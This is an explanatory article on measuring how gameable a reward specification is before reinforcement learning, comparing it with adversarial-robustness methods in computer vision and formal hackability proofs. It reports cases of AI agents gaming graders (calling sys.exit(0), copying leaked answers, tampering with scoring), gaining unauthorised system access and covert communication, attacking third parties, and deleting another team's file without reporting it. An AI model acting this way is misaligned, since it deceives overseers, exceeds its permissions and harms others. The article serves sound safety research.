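# Measuring how easily a reward can be gamed before it is used in training

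## What is a gameable reward, and why measure it before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward specification turns what it did into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The number rarely captures everything the designers want, so a system can sometimes raise it by doing something they would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. Most work on reward hacking studies systems that have already learned to exploit their reward. Fewer studies try to measure how easily a system could exploit a given reward before anyone trains on it, much as computer vision researchers measure how small a change to a picture can fool an image classifier.

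### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After each action, or only at the end of a task, the system receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the total reward over a whole attempt, usually with a discount on rewards that come later. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

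G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π), the average of G over all the attempts π might make. In many language-model tasks, the only reward comes at the end, so the return equals that reward.

The true reward is the quantity the designers want maximised. For a coding assistant it might be whether the program does what the user needed, including in cases nobody thought to write down. No one can compute that in full, so training uses a proxy reward in its place. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives typical pairs: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests for working code. A proxy reward is gameable if a policy can raise it while the true reward falls. (Formal definitions add conditions on which policies to compare.)

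A proxy can be imperfect for years without doing damage. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, connect proxy failures to Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They say that selection or optimisation exposes a mismatch between a proxy and the goal it stands for. For example, a test suite with a gap in it may grade honest programmers well but become unreliable once something searches for the gap.

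### Four kinds of reward specification

The oldest kind of reward is a handwritten function. A collection of early cases by DeepMind researchers includes a boat-racing game in which the boat could score by picking up bonus items along the course. It learned to speed in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

A reward model is a neural network trained on human or machine judgements to score responses. Rogero retells a case from OpenAI, which built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. Responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher than similar responses without them, so the models in training learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune further models, and the habit spread to those models too.

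Coding and mathematics tasks mostly use a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer earns reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of what models learn from cheating, uses a coding environment with two known loopholes. A program can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the run with a success code before any test has checked it. It can also recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

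The remaining kind of reward comes from a judge who looks at the work and grades it. In another of the early DeepMind cases, the judge was a person. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, but it hovered in front of the ball instead, and the observer mistook this for a grasp. Language models now do much of this judging, and they have the same weakness when they see only part of what matters, such as a final message without the work behind it.

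### How optimisation finds the hole

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-n, which draws n responses from a model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. If one response in 1,000 contains an exploit that outscores any honest answer, the chance of selecting an exploit is 1.6% with n = 16. Increasing n raises that chance to 63% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 5,000, without any change to the reward or the model.

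Training on verifier rewards goes further because it changes the model. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the update makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. A false positive, meaning wrong work that the verifier accepts, is reinforced as much as correct work. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, a cheat may be the only attempt that passes, in which case the model learns only to cheat from that problem. *Shallow Beliefs* uses this effect on purpose. Its environment contains 103 coding problems whose test cases the researchers made incorrect, so that a correct program fails them.

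Training also needs a measure of how far it has moved the model. The usual one is KL divergence, which compares the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ rarely gave. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its responses before training and in half of them afterwards, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. Samples, training steps and KL divergence all measure the optimisation budget, which is the amount of search or training applied to a reward.

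### Gameable, brittle, and prone to hacking

The word "hackable" often covers three properties that don't always occur together. Two of them, gameability and brittleness, are properties of the reward specification. Gameability is judged against the true reward, and a reward is brittle if it changes a lot in response to changes that don't affect true quality. The third, the tendency to hack, is a property of the policy.

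A mathematics checker that accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5" is brittle, because the same answer earns different rewards, but it is not gameable, because no wrong answer passes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a set of multi-step computer tasks for language-model agents, contains the opposite case. One task asks the agent to build a small machine-learning system and report its accuracy. The submission checker looks for three numbers in a report and for a model file, which it never opens. Rewording the report would not change the result, so the checker is hardly brittle, but it is gameable, because an empty file and invented numbers pass. OpenAI's goblin reward was both brittle and gameable, because a detail irrelevant to quality changed the score and the policy could freely produce that detail.

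Thaman built the benchmark to measure agents' tendency to hack. Each agent works in a sandbox with a command line, a Python interpreter and a written task, and the instructions do not mention cheating or oversight. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer on hidden data. Separately, a set of fixed rules is used to scan the log of everything the agent did and flag exploits in six categories, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring code and faking intermediate steps. A run can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. In one task, the agent had to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log file, which takes about eight tool calls without cheating. OpenAI's o3 used two tool calls to list the directory, find a file of precomputed answers that the task description never mentioned, and copy out the answers.

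The benchmark varies the policy, the environment and the task difficulty, so it illustrates well why one exploit rate cannot represent all three.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Tasks, graders, sandbox | 0.6% to 13.9% |
| Environment: ordinary to hardened | The 13 models | 6.5% to 0.8% |
| Honest work made harder, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model, available exploits | 0.0% to 1.8% |
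| Honest work made harder, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Model, available exploits | 13.9% to 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by having it imitate good examples, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The specification was the same for both, so the gap between them comes from the policies. The comparison is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because the models differ in all their later training, and Thaman treats it as observational. V3's figure of 0.6% is also imprecise, since with a few hundred scored observations per model it amounts to one or two flagged cases. Even so, the confidence intervals are far apart (0.1% to 2.6% for V3, 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero).

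Hardening means changing the specification and its surroundings. Thaman randomised intermediate outputs, checked each step, tightened the format rules, protected the files used in grading and restricted what the agent could read. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Thaman planted no weaknesses in the unhardened environment, which followed the common practice of often keeping tests in a folder that the agent can open. The fall measures how much less gameable the environment became for those 13 models, and a stronger model may exploit weaknesses that they did not find.

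The harder task variants keep the same exploits but require more honest work, raising the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models on these variants. Whether a model uses an exploit seems to depend partly on how much work the honest solution takes, which nobody can determine by examining the exploit alone.

How often a policy games a reward depends on its tendency to use exploits as well as its ability to find them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of 13 types of exploit and then tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when the researchers told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

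The spread is even larger among current models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, listing the share of runs in which agents using each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. In one failure described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still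 using and finished without reporting it. Small differences between models mean little, because Gray Swan ran each variant five times and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so the range from 0.8% to 62.8% reflects differences between the models and doesn't measure how gameable the scenarios are. Astra's rate doesn't show that such tasks are safe to train on, because the loopholes are still there and training selects for whatever scores well.

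### Why measure before training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. Rogero describes a case in which OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training, but days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system. By the time a company finds such a problem, it has already used the computing power, and the model's weights already encode the behavior.

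Telling a trained model not to game its reward does not reliably stop it. In a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80% with the original prompt. The rate was 70% when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the designer probably intended.

The most direct evidence of what a bad set of rewards can do comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what an ordinary training run might have produced if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect reward hacking.

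Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, as expected, and the cheating carried over to far more serious acts. In one simulated security exercise, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to target anything outside the exercise. It attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real. In a simulation of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, it stole credentials, moved through the computing cluster, and tried to fetch the answer key and take over the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before the training on hackable environments never carried out an unauthorised attack.

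Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misaligned option that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or seeking reward beyond the task at hand. This is reassuring, but it also makes the problem harder to detect, because a model that misbehaves only when there is a grader will pass many ordinary checks. In takeaways published with the abstract, one of the researchers says it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model is misaligned. If checks after training miss the problem, there is more reason to examine the rewards beforehand.

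The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows what changed over the whole run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hackable rewards, because that checkpoint had also done less reinforcement learning of any kind. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers use a cleaner control by training other models on the same environment with all its holes patched. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent security incidents. Their design also starts from environments already known to be hackable. Testing whether 80 mildly hackable environments would do as much damage as 80 severely hackable ones requires a scale for how hackable each environment is.

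### What a useful metric has to do

Such a scale has to be computable before training, when the policy that would hack the reward does not yet exist. Researchers must substitute either a mathematical argument that covers all policies or an attacker, meaning a person, program or model that searches for bad work that scores high. The EleutherAI result suggests that researchers should explicitly tell model attackers to look for exploits, because otherwise the score will partly measure how willing the models are to exploit the reward. The attacker also needs a way to tell that the work is bad. The true reward is rarely available in full, so hidden tests or human inspection usually have to stand in for it.

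Gameability scores should also be comparable across rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it shouldn't change the score either. Comparing different kinds of specification is harder. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had tests that accepted an incorrect fix. That rate is a clear measure for a verifier, but a learned reward model gives graded scores with no pass mark, so there is no obvious way to state its weaknesses in the same unit.

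A gameability score has to be reported for a specific optimisation budget, such as the number of responses sampled. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 responses is unlikely to appear in a sample of 16 but almost certain to appear in a sample of 5,000. This risk is harder to calculate for training than for best-of-n sampling, because each update changes how often the exploit occurs in the next batch.

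Finally, the score has to predict harm, which depends on whether training finds the loophole and how much true reward is lost when it does. Too many goblins and stolen credentials both count as reward hacking, and a metric that only counts loopholes would treat them alike. Theorists measure the loss as regret, the amount of true reward given up by using one policy instead of a better one. Predicting whether a model will use an exploit also seems difficult, since exploit rates rose on Thaman's harder tasks while the exploits stayed the same. Testing whether a metric is predictive requires scoring several rewards, training on all of them, and comparing the scores with the results, preferably with a patched copy of each environment as a control.

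## How is robustness measured in computer vision, and does the method transfer to rewards?

Computer vision has the most developed methods for measuring how easily someone can fool a neural network. A typical result is "74% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255", which gives both a score and the strength of the attack used to measure it. Much of the procedure carries over to rewards, but it relies on an assumption about small changes that most rewards do not satisfy.

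### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers x, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an accurate classifier return almost any label they chose. They altered photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly until it labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

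Image classifiers can be fooled by changes so small that random noise of the same size has little effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half right. Much smaller changes, chosen to fool it, brought its accuracy to zero. Average accuracy on noisy inputs is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) accordingly defines adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations.

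To turn this into a measurement, researchers first fix which changes the attacker may make. The usual choice is a norm ball, meaning every image within a distance ε of the original:

{x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its usual limit is ε = 8/255, so each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

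Researchers choose these limits so that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any permitted change, so an attack has succeeded if the model gives any other label, and nobody has to look at the altered picture to check.

### Four ways to state the result

The smallest fooling perturbation is the least change that makes the classifier f give a label other than the true one, y:

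minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

A larger minimum means a more robust classifier on that image. Robust accuracy works the other way round, by fixing ε and counting the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which a particular attack finds a mistake. If the attacker starts only from images that the classifier gets right, then

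robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Under attack, a classifier with 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy mislabels about 21% of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It calculates how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats, often for 100 steps or more. The search can miss adversarial examples, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

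A lower bound requires a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by building a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that f gives the top label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the label that g returns, where

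R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could reach that distance by changing one pixel value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred pixel values by about 16 steps each.

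The formula assumes the worst f consistent with pA. Altering the image by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, f has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift, and the top label's probability falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). This probability reaches one half, where g's answer could change, at d = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. They estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

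The certificate guarantees that g's label stays the same within the radius, but that label may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that g labels correctly with a certificate. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Larger radii needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

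### What weak attacks taught the field

The field's biggest measurement problem was that researchers repeatedly mistook a failed attack for a strong defence, when an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some, for example, passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient, which left projected gradient descent with no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still existed.

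Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally when computing the label, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With this and two related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defences.

Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to target the specific defence under test. By 2020, they evaluated nearly all new defences this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences and defeated them all using only known tools. In several cases, the original evaluators had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for fooling the classifier, so even the input with the highest possible loss might not have been misclassified. A gameable reward is also a poor proxy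 for its goal, but in these evaluations the poor proxy made the attack look weak.

Such mistakes can be very simple. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence, published at a top security conference, whose classifier became more accurate when he followed the gradient. He reversed the direction by changing one character, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with about 92% on clean images.

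Croce and Hein (2020) tried to set a minimum standard for measuring robustness in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Three use gradients in different ways and one uses only the classifier's outputs. They applied it to more than 50 published models and measured lower robustness than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 models. RobustBench, a later public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, excludes some designs that standard attacks handle badly, such as randomised classifiers, and records any lower score that a custom attack achieves.

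The RobustBench leaderboard is now fairly static. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel counts 98 defended models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, the newest from 2024. As of April 2026, the top model had 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% ordinary accuracy, compared with 0% and 94.78% for an undefended model. AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, still overestimates the robustness of some defences. The second-placed model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. Another model falls from 71.28% to 64.20%.

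For one older entry on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees at least 32.24% robust accuracy and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a percentage point. But the model's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. Most defended models lose some ordinary accuracy, and Bunzel finds that they trail undefended models of the same or similar architecture by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the track.

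Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the tools of 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but language-model agents have since begun to carry them out. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that an agent broke 75% of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real ones. An agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates probably understate what an automated attacker can now do.

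### Translating the toolkit

Each part of the vision toolkit has a counterpart for rewards.

| In vision | For rewards |
|---|---|
| Image | Response, or the full record of an agent's actions |
| True label | True quality of the work |
| Classifier | Reward specification |
| Wrong label | High reward for bad work |
| Norm ball of radius ε | Policies reachable within an optimisation budget |
| Attack | Optimisation of the proxy, by best-of-n or training |
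| Robust accuracy at ε | True reward that remains at a given budget |
| Certified radius | Budget within which a proof rules out a given loss |

The norm ball, which limits how far an attacker can edit an image, is the part of the vision method that changes most when applied to rewards. Reinforcement learning has no original response to edit. It makes some responses more likely than others, so the natural equivalent of the norm ball is the set of policies that a given amount of optimisation can reach.

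A more literal translation of the vision method would be to measure brittleness by editing individual responses without changing their quality and checking whether the reward changes. In vision, a classifier is brittle exactly when an attack on it can succeed, because any change of label inside the ball is an error. For rewards, one can occur without the other, as with the mathematics checker that rejects "0.5" and the submission checker that never opens the model file.

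The lesson about weak attacks transfers well. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. A low gameability score from a search therefore means only that this particular attacker found little in the time it had. (This affects audits of test suites as much as tests of reward models.)

Some of the checks used on attacks in computer vision can carry over to rewards too. In vision, a larger ε should raise the success rate, an attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. For rewards, a larger budget should never lower the best proxy score found, and a trained attacker should score at least as high as best-of-n sampling from the starting model. Planting a known loophole to see whether the attacker finds it would also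 be sensible. Failing any of these checks suggests that the attack is weak, and the score should not count as evidence that the reward is safe.

### Where the analogy fails

The largest difficulty in transferring the method to rewards is that even a small change to a response can alter its quality. Changing "<" to "<=" can break a program, and deleting "not" can reverse a medical recommendation. A complete rewrite, however, may leave the quality unchanged. Vision researchers know in advance the right answer for all images within a small distance of the original, but distance in characters gives no such assurance for responses.

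Certificates also become weaker when applied to text instead of images. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, adapts randomised smoothing by randomly altering characters in a prompt. Its original guarantee assumes that a malicious prompt always stops working once k or more characters of its adversarial part have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two open models and found that attack success declines gradually instead. In one fitted curve for Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. They replace the assumption with a failure probability estimated from data, so their certificate depends on how well the tested attacks represent future ones. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, so it doesn't require an assumption of this kind.

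Judging whether an attack has succeeded is also harder for rewards. In vision, one label per test image covers every altered version of it. With rewards, each new program that scores well has to be judged afresh, and if both the proxy and the stand-in for the true reward wrongly score it highly, it will count as good work. In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks researchers to develop metrics that show when a reward model disagrees with held-out evaluations. Separately, it asks how to quantify the "level of adversariality" of a test, so that evaluators can tell a model's own misbehaviour from misbehaviour they forced out of it.

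The adversary also differs. Vision researchers usually give the attacker full access to the classifier's weights and look for the worst input in the ball. In reinforcement learning, the policy is typically trained using only the scores of the responses it produces. An exploit that the policy would never produce may do no harm in training, even if a researcher with full access could construct it easily. A test can therefore miss exploits that training will find if its attacker is too weak, or report exploits that training would never reach if its attacker is too strong.

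### A general form for gameability

The following formula does not come from the literature. It is a summary of what the vision toolkit becomes once policies replace images:

G(b) = max [J(π₀) − J(π)], over all policies π with J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π₀) and D(π, π₀) ≤ b

J is the expected true reward, J_proxy is the expected proxy reward and π₀ is the starting policy. D measures how much optimisation it takes to get from π₀ to π, for example as a KL divergence, and b is the optimisation budget. G(b) is the largest fall in true reward among policies within the budget that score strictly higher than π₀ on the proxy. If no such policy lowers the true reward, G(b) is zero.

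Rescaling the proxy doesn't change G(b), and a larger budget never lowers it. G(b) is in the same units as the true reward, so comparing two tasks still requires a common scale for what counts as a serious loss.

Suppose that on a coding problem, a model writes a correct program 50% of the time, a program that fails the tests 49% of the time, and a cheat that passes the tests 1% of the time. Only correct programs have true value, so the true reward is 0.50, while the proxy reward, which counts every program that passes the tests, is 0.51. The worst policies keep the proxy reward just above 0.51 while replacing correct programs with cheats.

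| Budget b (KL divergence) | Correct | Cheats | G(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 41% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.67 | 25% | 26% | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 51% | 0.50 |

Training might not lead to this worst case. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, whether correct or a cheat. If it removes all failures, it ends with 98% correct programs and 2% cheats, at a KL divergence of about 0.67. The true reward then nearly doubles, although the same KL budget permits a loss of 0.25 in the worst case.

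G(b) is thus pessimistic, because it includes policies that barely improve the proxy, which training favors only weakly. Restricting the comparison to policies that training is likely to produce would make the measure more realistic, but this requires predicting which exploits training will find. The outcome also depends on whether the model can solve the problem honestly. If it never does, the same reweighting leaves only cheats. The formula then gives no loss on that problem, because the true reward was already zero, unless the designers score a cheat below an honest failure.

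A reward can have a low G(b) and still be useless. A reward that gives every response the same score has a G(b) of zero at every budget, because no policy can score higher, but a model can learn nothing from it. Vision researchers report ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy for a similar reason. A gameability score likewise needs an accompanying measure of how well the reward grades ordinary work.

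Nobody can compute G(b) for a large language model, because that would require searching all policies and knowing the true reward of each. Practical metrics approximate or replace parts of it. Some formal definitions drop the budget and consider every policy in a set. Distances between reward functions are meant to bound the loss without a search. Overoptimisation curves track the policies that one optimiser reaches as b grows. Attacks on reward models search for individual bad responses that score highly. Audits of test suites count the wrong answers that pass but don't measure the size of the loss.

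### Does training need a robust reward?

Most work on adversarial images concerns outside attackers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that vulnerability to adversarial inputs is also a safety problem in training, even without an attacker. Many plans for making an AI system safe use a helper model, most commonly a reward model, to train or check the main one. If the helper supplies the training signal, anything that fools it earns reward, so the training process searches for ways to fool it. The essay notes that this "adversary" may be only a simple optimisation algorithm, but considers that enough, because simple algorithms already find adversarial examples in much more complicated networks.

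The risk therefore depends on how the helper is used. The essay rates it as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system copies demonstrations and gains nothing by fooling a judge. It also rates the risk as low to medium for auditing tools that only check the finished model. That risk rises if developers adjust the training and try again after a failed check, because this selects for models that pass the checks.

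The essay warns against relying on the possibility that more capable helpers will be harder to fool. Its main evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used for the Go program KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. The result is striking because Go programs train specifically to withstand opponents, though the essay acknowledges that the result may not generalise. The essay put the chance that adversarial robustness is solved before AI transforms the economy at 20%, that it is solved after that point at 45%, and that it is never solved at 35%.

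A reader commenting on the essay accepted that a fixed reward model will fail under enough optimisation, but denied that training needs a robust one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers can keep collecting human judgements during training. When the policy finds a response that fools the reward model, people mark that response down and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model only has to be right on average about what the current policy produces. Weak robustness then mainly reduces sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgements to reach the same result. The reader expected sample efficiency to improve as models grow, and any remaining failures to be benign and to show up early.

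A co-author of the essay replied that the extra work could be enormous if people had to correct nearly every exploit separately. Training a model to exceed human performance may also take far more steps than people can label, so the policy could exploit the reward model before people correct it.

The reply is persuasive where people often review fresh outputs and can recognise bad ones. It is weaker for test suites, which don't change until somebody notices a problem. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment is also evidence against the expectation that failures will be benign, though it does not show what would happen if training included regular corrections.

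If developers correct the reward during training, the budget b only has to cover the optimisation between one correction and the next. A reward model that fails badly at a KL divergence of 10 may be usable if developers correct it with new human judgements each time the policy has moved by a KL divergence of 1. For a test suite that nobody plans to revise, b has to cover the whole training run.

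## When can a reward be gamed at all, and by how much?

G(b) measures the largest loss of true reward within an optimisation budget b. A simpler question, ignoring the budget, is whether raising the proxy can ever lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formalised this question and proved that it can for almost every proxy that differs from the true reward. Because nearly every proxy fails this test, it cannot separate good proxies from bad ones, so later researchers have looked for ways to adapt the definition to measure how much a proxy can be gamed.

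### Two policies in opposite order

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable, or gameable, on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π′ to π raises the expected proxy reward J₂ and lowers the expected true reward J₁. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy reward must strictly rise and the true reward must strictly fall, so a proxy that merely fails to distinguish two policies does not count as hackable.

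The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, regardless of the training algorithm. Skalse and colleagues chose this approach because they could not assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, or rule out a sudden jump to a very different one.

A proxy is trivially unhackable if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order, or if it is constant, so that no policy can raise it. A designer who could write down an equivalent reward would not need a proxy, so the practical question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

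### Why almost every proxy fails

The proof rests on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state s and an action a is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

F(s, a) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · [1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, otherwise 0]

The expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count:

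J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions

This makes the return linear in the visit counts, so if one policy's counts are halfway between those of two others, its return is halfway between their returns. For a language model that answers a prompt once, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the visit counts are the probabilities of the responses.

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. The good one has a true reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.5 and the bad one 0. A proxy gives them 1, 0.6 and 0, so it ranks them correctly and its only error is 0.1, on the mediocre response. A policy that always gives the mediocre response has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives the good response 55% of the time and the bad one 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. Switching from this mixed policy to the one that always gives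 the mediocre response raises the proxy reward by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05, so the proxy is hackable.

This is unavoidable because returns are linear in the visit counts. All the policies with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, which in the example is a straight line. The policies with the same proxy return lie on another. If the two lines differ, they cross at the given policy and divide its surroundings into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. To avoid this, the lines must coincide everywhere. The proxy return is then either the true return rescaled and shifted, or its exact reverse, which is as hackable as a reward can be. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are therefore unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant.

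*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same result in a different way, as part of a theory that also covers errors in learned simulators. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the old and new policies form an inverted pair. If no policy allows such a change, the two returns must rank all policies in the same order.

Ignoring implausible policies does not help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies close to the best proxy score and for policies that are nearly deterministic. It needs only a small region in which every action's probability can vary independently. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its policies need not fill such a region, and the theorem may not apply. Even then, a model that can trade off just three responses, as in the example, has an inverted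 pair.
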